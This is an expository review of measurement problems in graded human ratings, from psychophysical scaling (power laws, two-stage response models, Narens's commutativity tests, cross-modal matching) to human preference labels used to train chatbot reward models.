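# Do graded human ratings measure preferences or response habits?

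## What a graded rating could be measuring

In a graded rating, a person says how much, not only which. The rating may be a number from 1 to 10, a mark on a slider, or any number the person chooses. Psychologists collect graded ratings of how loud a tone or how heavy a weight seems. Survey researchers collect them on happiness and political opinion, and economists collect something similar when they ask the most a person would pay for something. Companies that build chatbots pay people to rate the chatbots' answers. All of them then do arithmetic on the numbers, which makes sense only if the numbers stand for something that has a size.

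Two people hear the same two tones, one soft and one loud. The first person rates them 10 and 20, and the second rates them 10 and 40. This difference could have several explanations, and the ratings alone can't distinguish between them. The loud tone may sound louder to the second person, relative to the soft one. Both people may hear the same thing, but the second may use a wider range of numbers. Or the second person may have picked 40 arbitrarily on first hearing the loud tone and stuck to it since.

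The *underlying value* is how strong, good or bad something is to a person, regardless of how they report it. The *response function* is the rule by which the person turns that value into a number or some other response, and researchers can observe only the response.

### Giving numbers and squeezing handles

Much of the thinking about graded ratings comes from psychophysics, the study of how people's responses depend on physical stimuli. In its most influential method, magnitude estimation, the observer tries to assign numbers proportional to the apparent magnitudes of a series of stimuli (Stevens, 1958, *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*).

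In a version of the task that Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021) used in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, a participant sits in a dim room before a screen with two grey rectangles. The experimenter has given one of them, the reference, the number 10, which psychologists call the modulus. If the other rectangle looks twice as bright, the right answer is 20, and if it looks half as bright, 5. Ten times as bright is 100 and a tenth as bright is 1. Mertens and colleagues point out that the scale is lopsided, because everything darker than the reference has to fit between 0 and 10, while everything brighter can take any number above 10. People who think in differences rather than ratios will find this awkward, since rating two dark rectangles 2 and 1 reports the same ratio as rating two bright ones 100 and 50, though the first pair of numbers differs by 1 and the second by 50.

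The experimenter can also let participants choose the modulus. In 1968 Curtis, Attneave and Harrington, in *A test of a two-stage model of magnitude judgment*, had people lift hidden weights by pulling on tabs at the end of a fishing line. Participants chose the first number, and each later number had to express how heavy a weight seemed relative to the one just before it. After a weight called 27, for example, one that seemed five times as heavy would get 130 or 140. The experimenters also told people not to try to be consistent. If a different number now seemed right for a weight they had already judged, they should give the new number. The experimenters evidently worried that people would repeat a remembered number instead of judging the weight they were lifting.

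In cross-modality matching, participants use no numbers and instead adjust one kind of stimulus until it feels as strong as another. In *Growth of sensation on seven continua as measured by force of handgrip* (Stevens, Mack and Stevens, 1960), students and professional staff squeezed a hand dynamometer, a handle that registers force, to match the felt strength of lights, noises, tones, vibrations and electric currents. They squeezed harder for a brighter light.

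### The power law

Stevens held that for qualities such as brightness, loudness, heaviness and duration, equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations. If doubling the light from a faint lamp makes it look 1.25 times as bright, then doubling the light from a strong lamp does so too. A rule of this kind leads to a power function:

R = a × S^b

Here S is the physical strength of the stimulus, R is the response, and a is a constant that depends on the units and the modulus. The exponent b determines how fast the response grows with the stimulus. Multiplying the stimulus by any factor c multiplies the response by c^b, at any starting strength.

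To estimate b, researchers present each stimulus several times, average the responses to it (usually with a geometric mean or a median) and take logarithms of both sides:

log R = log a + b × log S

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope b. Suppose a person gives the numbers 5, 10 and 20 to lights with luminances of 1, 10 and 100. Each tenfold increase in luminance doubles the answer, so the slope is log 2 / log 10, or about 0.30. Another person who answers 50, 100 and 200 produces a higher, parallel line, with a different constant a but the same exponent. A tendency to give big numbers therefore doesn't affect the exponent here. The difference between the two listeners at the start is more troublesome because it does affect the exponent. For the same pair of tones, one doubled the number and the other quadrupled it, so the second listener's fitted exponent is exactly twice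 the first's.

In real data, the points at the weak end of the range often fall away from the line. Curtis and colleagues, like others before them, added a constant to the formula to account for this. Some studies have found that the power function fits averages over many people better than it fits individuals, though others have found that it fits both well.

Responses grow more slowly than the stimulus when the exponent is below 1, in proportion to it when the exponent is 1, and faster when the exponent is above 1. Stevens's early work on brightness gave exponents of roughly 0.3. With an exponent of 0.33, it takes about eight times the light to double the reported brightness. For electric current through the fingers, Stevens found an exponent of 3.5, so raising the current by about 22 percent doubles the response. These figures are averages, and exponents for the same kind of stimulus differ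 widely between people and between laboratories.

The exponents also predict how people match one sensation to another. Suppose the felt force of a squeeze grows as the 1.7 power of the actual force F, as number judgments indicated, and brightness grows as the 0.33 power of the luminance L. When a squeeze feels as strong as a light looks, F^1.7 is proportional to L^0.33, so F is proportional to L^(0.33/1.7), or about L^0.19. Stevens, Mack and Stevens found that number judgments predicted the form of the matching function for all five kinds of stimuli, even though the people squeezing the handle reported no numbers.

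### One exponent from two stages

Stevens took the fitted exponent to describe sensation. This assumes that people report sensations in numbers proportional to them. Attneave suggested in 1962 that numbers have a felt size of their own, which need not grow in proportion to their arithmetical size. If 100 does not feel ten times as large as 10, a person who honestly tries to match numbers to sensations will produce a distorted scale.

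The two-stage model puts this into algebra. Leaving out the constants, the stimulus S first gives rise to an underlying value V, and the person then turns V into a report R:

V = S^p

R = V^m

Substituting the first line into the second gives R = S^(p × m). The slope on the log-log plot is therefore p × m, where p is the exponent for the value and m is the exponent of the response function. The slope equals p only when m is 1.

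Suppose one light is sixteen times as strong as another, and two people both rate the weaker light 10 and the stronger one 20. For the first person, p is 0.5, so the underlying values are in a ratio of 4 to 1. This person's m is also 0.5, so the ratings are in a ratio of 2 to 1, the square root of 4. For the second person, p is 0.25, so the underlying values are in a ratio of only 2 to 1, and m is 1, so the ratings keep that ratio. Both people have a fitted exponent of 0.25, even though the first sees a contrast twice as large as the second does. More trials would make the estimate of p × m more precise but leave p and m each as uncertain as before.

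The success of the handgrip predictions doesn't settle the value of m either. If people report every kind of sensation with the same m, their number judgments have the exponent p × m for both light and squeezing, where each has its own p. The predicted exponent for the match is one of these divided by the other, so m cancels. A correct prediction is therefore good evidence that people use numbers the same way for lights and squeezes, but it is no evidence that the numbers are proportional to the sensations.

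To separate the factors one needs a task in which they do different work. Curtis and colleagues asked people to judge the *difference* in heaviness between two weights. If a person forms the two values, subtracts one from the other and reports the result, then

R = (S₂^p − S₁^p)^m

up to constants. Now p acts on each weight and m acts on the difference, and a curve-fitting procedure can estimate both. Ten students judged all 28 pairs of eight weights between 10 and 310 grams, five times each, and afterwards judged the weights singly, ten times each. For the pooled data p came out at 0.645 and m at 1.141. Their product, 0.736, is close to the exponent of 0.746 that the judgments of single weights gave directly.

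Individual exponents for single weights ranged from 0.39 to 1.04. Estimates of p ranged only from 0.48 to 0.79, while estimates of m ranged from 0.71 to 1.92 and had a standard deviation more than three times that of p. On these figures, the apparent differences in how heaviness grows for different people were mostly differences in how they used numbers. Each person's product of p and m from the difference task also tracked their exponent for single weights. The product was 0.35 for the student with the lowest exponent, 0.39, and 1.10 for the student with the highest, 1.04.

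The split into p and m assumes that both stages are power functions and that people judge a difference by subtracting. The estimates come from ten participants. Curtis and colleagues left out four earlier participants, whose instructions were nearly the same but did not stress comparing each judgment with the one before. Those four had values of p from 0.30 to 1.00, a wider spread than among the ten. Curtis and colleagues attributed this to the instructions and held that including the four would have changed no important conclusion. They may be right, but if a small change in wording affects the estimates that much, part of a rating comes from the occasion and not from the person. Attneave's own earlier estimate also suggests this. It implied an m of about 2.5, far from the students' 1.14, and Curtis and colleagues concluded that the idea of a single, unvarying response function should be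 abandoned.

A more general version of the model drops the power functions. *Achieving across-laboratory replicability in psychophysical scaling* (2015) writes the response as R = C[P(S)], where P turns the stimulus into a percept and C turns the percept into a report. C is influenced by the person's understanding of the instructions, past experience with the numbers, the preceding stimuli and responses, the wish to please the experimenter, the experimenter's authority, and the noise outside the room. Some of these influences come from the person and others from the circumstances of the session, and the difference matters a lot when interpreting a rating. *What are we estimating* also starts from a model for each individual, developed by the mathematical psychologists Luce and Narens, and uses it to explain why fitted exponents are sensitive to the design of the experiment.

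### Four possible sources

Most people who use ratings hope they measure a *stable value*. In this case, the person has a lasting underlying value, and the response function converts it into a rating well enough that differences in the numbers reflect differences in the value.

A *stable response style* is a person's lasting way of using a scale whatever is being rated, such as a preference for its extremes or its middle. In the two-stage model, it is an m that a person carries from one task to the next. The use of numbers might well be such a habit. Zwislocki and Goodman (1980), in *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes*, concluded from experiments with line lengths that the subjective sizes of numbers form before the age of six and do not change afterwards. This suggests that the habit is permanent, but not that it differs greatly between people. Zwislocki and Goodman thought that people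 pair numbers with sensations in an absolute way, which would leave less room for such differences than Curtis and colleagues found.

The rating may also be a *response set by the occasion and repeated from memory*. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec gave the classic account in *Coherent Arbitrariness* in 2003. Suppose a buyer would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Asked whether they would pay $25 for the average bottle, the buyer could answer either way, and happens to say yes. That answer then constrains later ones. The average wine is now worth at least $25, so the rare wine must be worth more, and every later price has to fit. The prices will rise with quality and seem to reflect a settled scale of values, although a no to the first question would have led to a different and equally orderly set. In a similar experiment, the last two digits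 of students' social security numbers shifted what they said they would pay for ordinary goods, but nearly all of them agreed on which of two related goods was worth more.

Finally, a rating may measure a real value that the person constructs only when asked. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) contrast economists' traditional assumption that preferences exist before anyone asks about them with a newer view that people construct them from the task and its context. They say most researchers take an intermediate view, that people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of choice. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec go further and report cases in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

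An experiment with chatbot responses shows how hard it is to observe people constructing a preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two responses and then justify the choice. On four trials per person, the justification page secretly showed the response they had *not* chosen. Participants raised no objection in 91 percent of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. Forty percent of participants showed some form of awareness of the swaps. Wu takes the results as a sign that people form such preferences as they go, but they also fit other explanations. People may have had a good reason for their first choice and a poor memory for two unfamiliar paragraphs, or they may have trusted the page.

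A rating may also come from someone who has nothing to construct a preference from. Political scientists speak of a *non-attitude* when a respondent without an opinion gives an answer anyway, out of politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separates non-attitudes from constructed preferences on the ground that only a constructed preference carries any information, namely which considerations the person had in mind.

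The sources make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the way of responding, the day or the setting.

| Source of the rating | Another response, such as a match or a choice instead of a number | Another day, same question | Another setting: new reference, wording or irrelevant cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value | Differences between people carry over | Same answer, apart from noise | Same answer |
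| Stable response style | Differences between people shrink or change, if the habit concerns numbers | Same answer | Much the same answer, and the same habit shows in ratings of unrelated things |
| Response set by the occasion and remembered | Little carries over, unless the person translates the remembered number | Same answer while the memory lasts, then possibly a new one | The first answer follows the cue and later ones fit the first |
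| Value put together on the spot | Even the order of two options may reverse | Changes if other considerations come to mind | Follows the wording and the context |

Psychologists have seen the reversal in the last row. People sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher number.

The rows overlap in what they predict. Asking again an hour later in the same room cannot distinguish a stable value from a remembered number. Asking again after a year largely removes memory as an explanation, but a stable value and a stable style still predict the same result. A constructed value can also come out the same twice if the same question brings the same considerations to mind. Changing the response mode is a better test of style, but only if the style is specific to numbers. A cautious person who avoids large numbers may also avoid hard squeezes, and this habit would then look like a difference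 in value. Changing one thing at a time will usually rule out one or two sources. Isolating a single source requires a design that changes the response mode, allows enough time for people to forget, and varies the setting, and even then the answer may be a mixture.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is *reliable* if it gives the same result when repeated, and *valid* if it measures what its user intends. The usual index of reliability is the retest correlation, the correlation across people between their first and second scores. It is close to 1 if the people who gave the highest ratings in March also give the highest in June.

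A rating can be reliable without being valid. Someone who always reports with m = 0.5 will report a value ratio of 4 as a ratio of 2 every time. The reports are perfectly reliable, but they are wrong by a factor of two as a measure of how much larger one value is than the other. They still correctly show which value is larger, because any positive m preserves the order. The validity of a rating therefore depends on how it is used. Averaging many answers reduces random error, which improves reliability, but it doesn't reduce a distortion that the answers share.

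The same distinction matters for the ratings behind AI systems. A graded preference label is a person's judgment of how good an AI answer is, or how much better it is than another. Developers record these labels to train or test AI systems. They also train a reward model on many human judgments so that it can score new answers, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

Suppose annotators are told to rate answers for helpfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine one who takes "helpful" to mean informative, another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third who looks for advice one can act on. Each may give the same answer the same rating every time. Their retest correlation would then be high, so repeating the ratings would not reveal that the average mixes three different qualities. Detecting this requires asking the annotators what they took the word to mean,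 or comparing how different groups of them respond to several items that should measure the same thing.

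## What measurement theory says the numbers can show

Measurement theory, a branch of mathematical psychology, studies which conclusions about size a set of observations can support. A carpenter can show that one stick is twice as long as another by laying two copies of the shorter stick end to end against the longer one. Sensations can't be laid end to end, so theorists look for patterns that people's answers would have to follow if their numbers measured something.

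### What ratings and matches leave open

In the general two-stage model, R = C[P(S)], P gives the underlying value and C is the response function. Every rating would be the same if the true value were g(P), where g is any increasing function, such as squaring a positive number, and the person's response function first undid g and then applied C. This is why ratings determine only the product of the exponents, p × m, when both functions are powers. If the functions aren't restricted to powers, ratings don't determine their shapes either.

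Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) gave category ratings and magnitude estimates separate response functions. When an experimenter changes a scale from 9 categories to 20, the numbers change, but nobody would suppose that the sensations do. The psychologist Roger Shepard raised a similar objection to Stevens, that magnitude estimation does not account for a possible unknown transformation between the sensation and the response (summarised in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, 2019).

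People can match sensations without giving numbers, but the matches don't show how either sensation grows with intensity. Suppose a person adjusts a sound of intensity A until it seems as strong as a light of intensity L, and the settings follow A = L². As with the handgrip, the exponent of the match gives only the ratio of the two sensation exponents, here brightness divided by loudness. Exponents of 0.6 for brightness and 0.3 for loudness give a ratio of 2, and so do 1.2 and 0.6. The sensations could also be logarithmic, because if felt brightness is 0.6 × log L and felt loudness is 0.3 × log A, setting them equal again gives A = L².

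These accounts describe very different experiences. When the light becomes a hundred times as strong, it looks about 16 times as bright if the exponent is 0.6 and about 250 times as bright if the exponent is 1.2. On the logarithmic account, every hundredfold increase in strength adds the same amount to the light's apparent brightness.

The economist Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, credits Attneave and the psychologist Gösta Ekman, among others, with seeing that a number judgment is also a match between a sensation and the felt size of a number. Lights, tones, handgrips and numbers therefore form one network of matches. Each match shows only that two felt strengths are equal, and applying the same g to all the felt strengths preserves every equality, so adding more senses to the network cannot reveal g. The matches do rule out a mixture of types. As Sinn puts it, if one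 of the sensation functions is logarithmic, all of them must be. If brightness were logarithmic and loudness a power function, the match between them would not be a power function, but Stevens's matches were power functions.

Sinn thought that a different task, in which people space stimuli of one kind at equal distances, could decide between powers and logarithms. In 1872 the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau had eight artists paint a grey midway between black and white. Later experiments of this type mostly gave scales close to logarithmic, and Sinn thought they vindicated Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, who held that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

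The conclusion depends on people judging differences when an experimenter tells them to. Plateau took the midway grey to stand in equal *ratios* to black and white. Narens (2006), in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture*, points out that the experiment offered no evidence for equal ratios over equal differences, or the reverse. In a loudness experiment Garner published in 1954, 13 of 18 people chose the same middle sound whether they were trying to make the two steps equal differences or equal ratios. Warren Torgerson conjectured a few years later that people perceive only one quantitative relation between two stimuli. If so, whether the scale is logarithmic depends on whether the researcher writes that relation as a subtraction or a division.

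### Judging one thing or judging a pair

The argument so far assumes that each stimulus has a felt strength of its own. *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness* (Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum, 2021) traces the alternative to the mathematical psychologist David Krantz, who contrasted two theories of matching in the early 1970s.

According to the *mapping theory*, a light evokes a sensation of a certain strength, and the person finds the number or tone that has the same strength. A given light has one matching tone, whatever else the person has seen or heard that day. According to the *relation theory*, which Shepard later took up, people judge pairs. They give a number for how a light compares with some reference light. To match a tone to a light, they make two such comparisons equal, without having to equate a brightness with a loudness. If a light seems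 four times as bright as the reference light, the person sets a tone that seems four times as loud as the reference tone. With a quieter reference tone, the same light would get a quieter match.

If the mapping theory is right, a rating of 7 describes the item alone, however distorted the number may be. If the relation theory is right, it describes the item relative to whatever the person compared it with, and two people may both answer 7 while making different comparisons. The relation theory also makes the inner scale harder to recover, because matches show which pairs a person treats as having equal ratios, and those ratios stay equal when every felt strength is raised to the same power.

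One test is whether matches are transitive: if a light and a vibration both match the same tone, do they also match each other? Heller's *Cross-Modal Correspondence* describes a dispute over this that goes back to the 1930s. Erich von Hornbostel observed transitive matches and concluded that matches are absolute. Cohen rejected transitivity based on experiments and held that a match depends on where each stimulus lies within its own series. The available results seem to fall about halfway between the two predictions, so neither theory is likely to be entirely right.

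### Commutativity and multiplicativity

In 1996 Louis Narens published a theory that replaces the assumption that people use number words correctly with two testable conditions. The conditions are easiest to state for *ratio production*, in which the experimenter names a ratio and the person adjusts a stimulus to produce it. For a sound x, let f₃(x) be the sound a person sets when asked for one three times as loud as x.

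**Commutativity** requires that

f₂(f₃(x)) = f₃(f₂(x))

If the person triples the loudness and later doubles the result, the final sound should be the same as after doubling and then tripling.

**Multiplicativity** requires that

f₂(f₃(x)) = f₆(x)

The two steps should end at the sound that the person sets when asked, in one step, for six times the loudness.

Both conditions compare physical settings, such as decibel levels, so the experimenter can check them without measuring any sensation. If multiplicativity holds for all numbers, so does commutativity, because 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 are both 6, but commutativity can hold without multiplicativity.

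Narens proved what each condition licenses. The proofs need some background assumptions: the stimuli form an unbroken range from weak to strong, the person can always find a setting that satisfies the instruction, and a larger number always leads to a stronger setting. Given these, commutativity guarantees that there is a scale ψ on which each instruction multiplies by a constant:

ψ(f_p(x)) = c_p × ψ(x)

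The factor c₃ is the same whether the starting sound is soft or loud. The scale is a ratio scale, meaning that, like length, it is unique apart from its unit. But c₃ need not be 3. A researcher can set every c_p equal to p, and so take "three times" literally, only if multiplicativity also holds.

Suppose a person told to make a sound "twice" as loud multiplies its felt loudness by 1.8, and does so by 2.5 for "three times" and 5.5 for "six times". Following "twice" and "three times" in succession multiplies the loudness by 4.5 in either order, so this person satisfies commutativity. Multiplicativity fails because "six times" multiplies it by 5.5 instead. A person would violate commutativity if, for example, they added 10 units of loudness for "twice" and multiplied by 3 for "three times". Starting from 10 units, adding first gives 60 and multiplying first gives 40.

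Commutativity alone does not rule out that people judge differences. Ellermeier and colleagues point out that addition is commutative too, so if "twice" and "three times" both meant adding a fixed amount, the order still wouldn't matter. Narens derives Torgerson's conjecture from the separate assumption that ratio and difference judgments use the same ratio scale. On such a scale both kinds of instruction act as multiplications, so a person should reach the same loudness whether they triple a tone and then add a given interval of loudness or add the interval first. Narens tested this with Ellermeier and Dielmann in 2003, and four of six people ended at statistically the same level in both orders.

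A person can also pass a test of multiplicativity without using numbers literally. For example, someone asked to make a sound "p times" as loud might multiply its felt loudness by √p. This person would pass, since √2 × √3 = √6, even though their "three times" makes the sound feel only about 1.7 times as loud. On a scale that squares felt loudness, the same person's factors would be exactly 2, 3 and 6. Passing the test therefore wouldn't narrow down the exponent m of the two-stage model, but failing it would rule out a simple power function for any value of m.

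In one of the first tests, Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) had people adjust the loudness of sounds and found that commutativity held but multiplicativity did not. According to Narens, when people tripled and then doubled a sound, they ended up at roughly the loudness they would have set for "twelve times" rather than "six times". Studies of vision, and a later loudness study with halves, thirds and sixths, had the same outcome. Narens concluded that reading number words as the ratios they name is probably of little value for basic psychophysics, but that these tasks can still yield good ratio scales if researchers don't rely on the words.

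### Making a sound three times as loud as a light is bright

Luce, Steingrimsson and Narens extended the theory across the senses in 2010. If loudness and brightness share one inner scale, commutativity should hold even when a person goes from light to sound and back. Ellermeier and colleagues ran the first test with two senses.

The researchers tested 21 people in a soundproof chamber and excluded one who had sometimes judged the darkness of the light instead of its brightness. Each trial presented a burst of noise and a grey square together for half a second, with an instruction such as to make the sound twice as intense as the square was bright. The person clicked buttons to change the sound, and the pair repeated until the person was satisfied. That setting then served as the standard on a later trial in the opposite direction, so someone might set a noise twice as intense as the square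 and later set a square three times as intense as that noise. The "six times" route also needed two steps to return to the starting sense, so people made an equal match and then a sixfold increase. Each person made 168 settings over two sessions, 14 for each of 12 types of trial.

Everyone took each test twice, once starting from the light and once from the sound, which gives 40 tests of each condition.

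| Condition | Settings that should agree | Significant violations | Bayes factor above 3 in favour of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | ×2 then ×3, and ×3 then ×2 | 7 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Multiplicativity | ×1 then ×6, and the average of the two routes above | 17 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

Ellermeier and colleagues used a significance level of 10 percent, so chance alone would produce about four violations in 40 tests. The seven violations of commutativity are not far from that, and only one person violated it in both directions. The 17 violations of multiplicativity are far too many to attribute to chance. Even among the 33 tests in which commutativity passed, multiplicativity failed in 13, and the probability of that many failures by chance is below one in 100,000.

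Commutativity nearly held, which is evidence for an orderly inner scale. The two routes ended at about the same place despite passing through different intermediate levels of the other sense, as they would if "three times" had much the same effect at every starting level and in both senses. But multiplicativity failed for many people. For them, "three times" can't have been a literal tripling, or "twice" a literal doubling, because the steps don't combine as the numbers do.

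The failures also went in different directions in different experiments. For about three quarters of the participants, "six times" produced a stronger stimulus than doubling and tripling did. In the earlier experiments with a single sense, it typically produced a weaker one. If each number word had the same felt size for a person in every task, we would expect the error to go the same way in both cases, so the distortion seems to come at least partly from the task. Ellermeier and colleagues suggest that people who expect very strong stimuli may damp their sensations in advance. The researchers would have expected this to affect sound more than light, but the failures were equally large for both.

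The case for commutativity depends on accepting a null result. A test may find no violation because it is too weak to detect one, and with only 14 pairs of variable settings, a real difference could go unnoticed. Ellermeier and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are if the two routes agree than if they differ. Nearly all favoured commutativity, but only eight exceeded 3. By the same standard, multiplicativity had clear support in 15 tests. Ten of the 20 people had Bayes factors that favoured multiplicativity in both directions, so it may be defensible to take their numbers literally, within the limits above.

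Later experiments have weakened the case for exact commutativity. In *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions*, a follow-up from the same laboratory with new participants, nine of 26 tests showed a violation. Only six gave substantial Bayesian support for commutativity, and three favoured a violation. Across the two experiments, 16 of 66 tests showed a violation, whereas a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would produce six or seven. *On cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production for loudness and brightness* reports a replication with higher statistical power. The evidence from individuals was stronger, both for and against commutativity, but the group result was inconclusive.

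Heller (2023), in *A common representation of perceived intensity and the near-miss to cross-modal commutativity*, argues that a shared scale should produce small violations. Heller assumes that people judge lights against an internal reference brightness and sounds against an internal reference loudness. If a reference shifts depending on whether its stimulus is fixed or adjustable, the two routes will end at slightly different places. Heller's reanalysis of the 2021 data found large shifts of this kind, which predict small, systematic deviations that agree with people's responses. Such shifts would also account for the regression effect in matching, according to *Cross-modal matching and internal references*.

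Kohler and Heller point out in *About cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production* that, on this account, loudness and brightness can share a scale even if commutativity fails. That may well be true, but it weakens the test. Commutativity was attractive because one simple comparison could have refuted the shared scale. Now a refutation has to show that the deviations from commutativity don't follow the pattern that shifting references predict.

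### Adding data on what people can tell apart

How well people detect small differences is another kind of evidence about the inner scale. For many stimuli, the smallest change people notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus, which is known as Weber's law. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 105 can just tell 200 from 210. Fechner assumed that every just noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation, and derived the logarithmic scale from that. But whether a person notices a change also depends on how much the sensation varies between presentations of the same stimulus.

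Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, put both influences in one formula. A stimulus s produces an internal response with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s), and sensitivity to small changes is

D(s) = |μ′(s)| / σ(s)

where μ′ is the slope of the mean. Under Weber's law, D is proportional to 1/s. A logarithmic mean with constant noise gives this result, because the slope of log s is 1/s. A mean proportional to s, with noise proportional to s, gives it too. For any rising curve μ there is some noise σ that fits the discrimination data, so those data can't identify μ on their own.

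Zhou and colleagues propose estimating μ, the mean internal response, from magnitude ratings. If average ratings grow as s^b, where s is stimulus intensity, the slope of μ is proportional to s^(b−1). Weber's law then holds only if the noise is proportional to s^(b−1) × s, or s^b, so the noise grows in proportion to the mean for any b. On this account, Weber's law and Stevens's power law, which had seemed to conflict, can both be true of the same internal response.

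The method separates the mean response from the noise but not from the response function, because it assumes that average ratings are proportional to μ (m = 1). Suppose that μ really grows as s^0.6 and the person reports it with m = 0.5. The ratings then grow as s^0.3, and the method returns a mean and a noise level that both grow as s^0.3, although both really grow as s^0.6. The two descriptions fit the ratings and the discrimination data equally well.

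If we knew the noise independently, we could tell which explanation is right. Zhou and colleagues take a noise rule from recordings of neurons, σ² = μ + g²μ², where μ is the mean response, σ² is its variance, and the constant g sets how fast the noise grows. With this rule they used discrimination data to predict average ratings of sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and the loudness of two kinds of sound. The predictions fitted all five well, and simpler noise rules often did worse. But they had fitted g and two other constants to the same ratings, and the best value of g ranged from 0.001 to 58. With constants this adjustable, the predictions could fit well even if the response function were moderately curved.

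A smaller experiment used the spread of each person's ratings to estimate the noise. In *An internal representation of contrast based on magnitude estimation compatible with discrimination*, Rodríguez Arribas, Linares and López-Moliner (2024) had five people rate visual contrasts and discriminate between them. The slope of the mean rating, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, reproduced a known irregularity in discrimination at low contrast. They concluded that magnitude estimation validly characterises internal responses. But if a smooth function converts internal responses into ratings, it stretches the slope and the standard deviation by nearly the same factor at each point, which cancels in the division. As long as reporting adds little noise, the two tasks should agree under almost any such function. The result is good evidence that both tasks draw on the same internal response,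 but it has little bearing on whether ratings are proportional to that response.

A noise level inferred from one task may not apply to another. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, people's imprecision grew with the range of numbers in use, but it grew as the square root of the range when they estimated numbers of items and as the 3/4 power when they compared them.

In *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise*, Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent (2026) reject the assumption that average ratings reflect μ because, they argue, ratings depend on how people use numbers as well as on what they sense. They prefer *difference scaling*, in which people see three clearly distinct stimuli and choose which of the two neighbouring pairs is further apart. The researcher then finds the scale values that best explain the choices. They tested the method in simulated experiments of 1,200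 trials by giving artificial observers known response curves and checking whether it recovered them. It recovered logarithmic curves and curves with exponents up to 1, even when different curves led to identical discrimination. Its estimates were clearly wrong for exponents of 2 and 3 with a lot of noise.

Aguilar and colleagues programmed their simulated observers to choose by subtracting one internal response from another. Zhou and colleagues suspect that people instead compare large differences by adding up the small discriminable steps in between. If so, difference scaling would give a logarithmic scale wherever Weber's law holds, whatever the underlying curve. A simulation can't show which method people use. Aguilar and colleagues suggest finding a kind of stimulus for which ratings and difference scaling disagree, and checking both against discrimination.

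### From tones to preferences

A tone has an intensity that an instrument can measure and a participant can adjust. The helpfulness of a chatbot's answer and the appeal of a holiday or a policy have no such physical scale. Without a physical measurement to use as S in the equations, researchers can't estimate an exponent or check for a straight line.

The identification argument still applies, and even less can be concluded from the ratings. Suppose a person rates three answers 2, 4 and 8. If the numbers are proportional to the underlying values, the gap between the second and third answers is twice the gap between the first and second. If the values are the logarithms of the numbers, the gaps are equal. The order is the same either way, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which reading of the gaps is correct. The contrast between mapping and relation theory also applies, since a person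 may judge an answer by itself or against the one they read just before.

Narens's conditions don't apply to most preferences because they require a stimulus that the participant can adjust continuously. A participant can't adjust an answer until it is three times as helpful as another. Amounts of money, however, can be adjusted this way. Sinn assumed that people perceive wealth in ratios, as they perceive lengths or numbers, and used laws of sensation to derive how much a person should pay for insurance. Experiments with tones and lights can make that assumption plausible, but they don't test it.

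How often a person prefers one answer to another doesn't by itself show how much more they value it. If they prefer answer A to answer B nine times out of ten, the gap in value may be large with a lot of noise in their choices, or small with very little noise. Scaling methods that follow the psychologist Louis Thurstone turn such percentages into distances, so they have to assume something about the noise. According to *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, Krantz and Stevens both objected that discriminability, or how reliably people can tell two things apart, is at best an indirect guide to magnitude.

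A researcher can compare differences in preference without collecting ratings, by asking whether A is better than B by more than C is better than D. Measurement theorists have shown that sufficiently orderly answers to such questions determine an interval scale, which gives the relative sizes of gaps but has an arbitrary zero and unit. The researcher can also check whether the answers follow a rule that such a scale requires. If the step from A to B is larger than the step from D to E, and the step from B to C is larger than the step from E to F, then the step from A to C must be larger than the step from D to F. Someone whose answers reliably broke this rule would have no scale of differences for a rating to measure.

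Even perfectly orderly answers give each person a separate scale with its own unit, as do the loudness scales that commutativity justifies. Such answers can show that one improvement matters twice as much as another to the same person, but not that an improvement matters twice as much to one person as to someone else. Comparing people requires a further assumption, such as that both use the top of the rating scale for things they value equally.

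## Testing the same people with another response or on another day

One person's number judgments aren't enough to separate the underlying value from the response function, but comparing many people across several tasks can show where their differences come from. If circles seem to grow faster to some people than to others, those people should have larger exponents for circles whether they respond with numbers or by squeezing a handle. If they only use a wider range of numbers, they should have larger exponents for anything they rate with numbers, and the difference should disappear when they use the handle.

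### Sharing a response or sharing a stimulus

*Subject differences in cross-modality matching* (Rule and Markley, 1971) made this comparison with 48 male students. Each man judged seven circles, with areas from 12.5 to 239.2 square centimetres, and seven patterns of 25 to 95 dots. He judged each set in two tasks, one using numbers and the other squeezing a dynamometer whose grip barely moved. For the number tasks, the experimenters first showed a circle or pattern from the middle of the range and called it 10. The men saw every stimulus four times in each task and finished all four tasks in one session, in varying orders. The researchers calculated an exponent for each man on each task, then correlated the exponents across men.

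| Pair of tasks | What the tasks share | Correlation between exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Circles by number, dots by number | Response | 0.46 |
| Circles by handgrip, dots by handgrip | Response | 0.70 |
| Circles by number, circles by handgrip | Stimuli | −0.11 |
| Dots by number, dots by handgrip | Stimuli | 0.33 |
| Circles by number, dots by handgrip | Neither | −0.03 |
| Dots by number, circles by handgrip | Neither | 0.20 |

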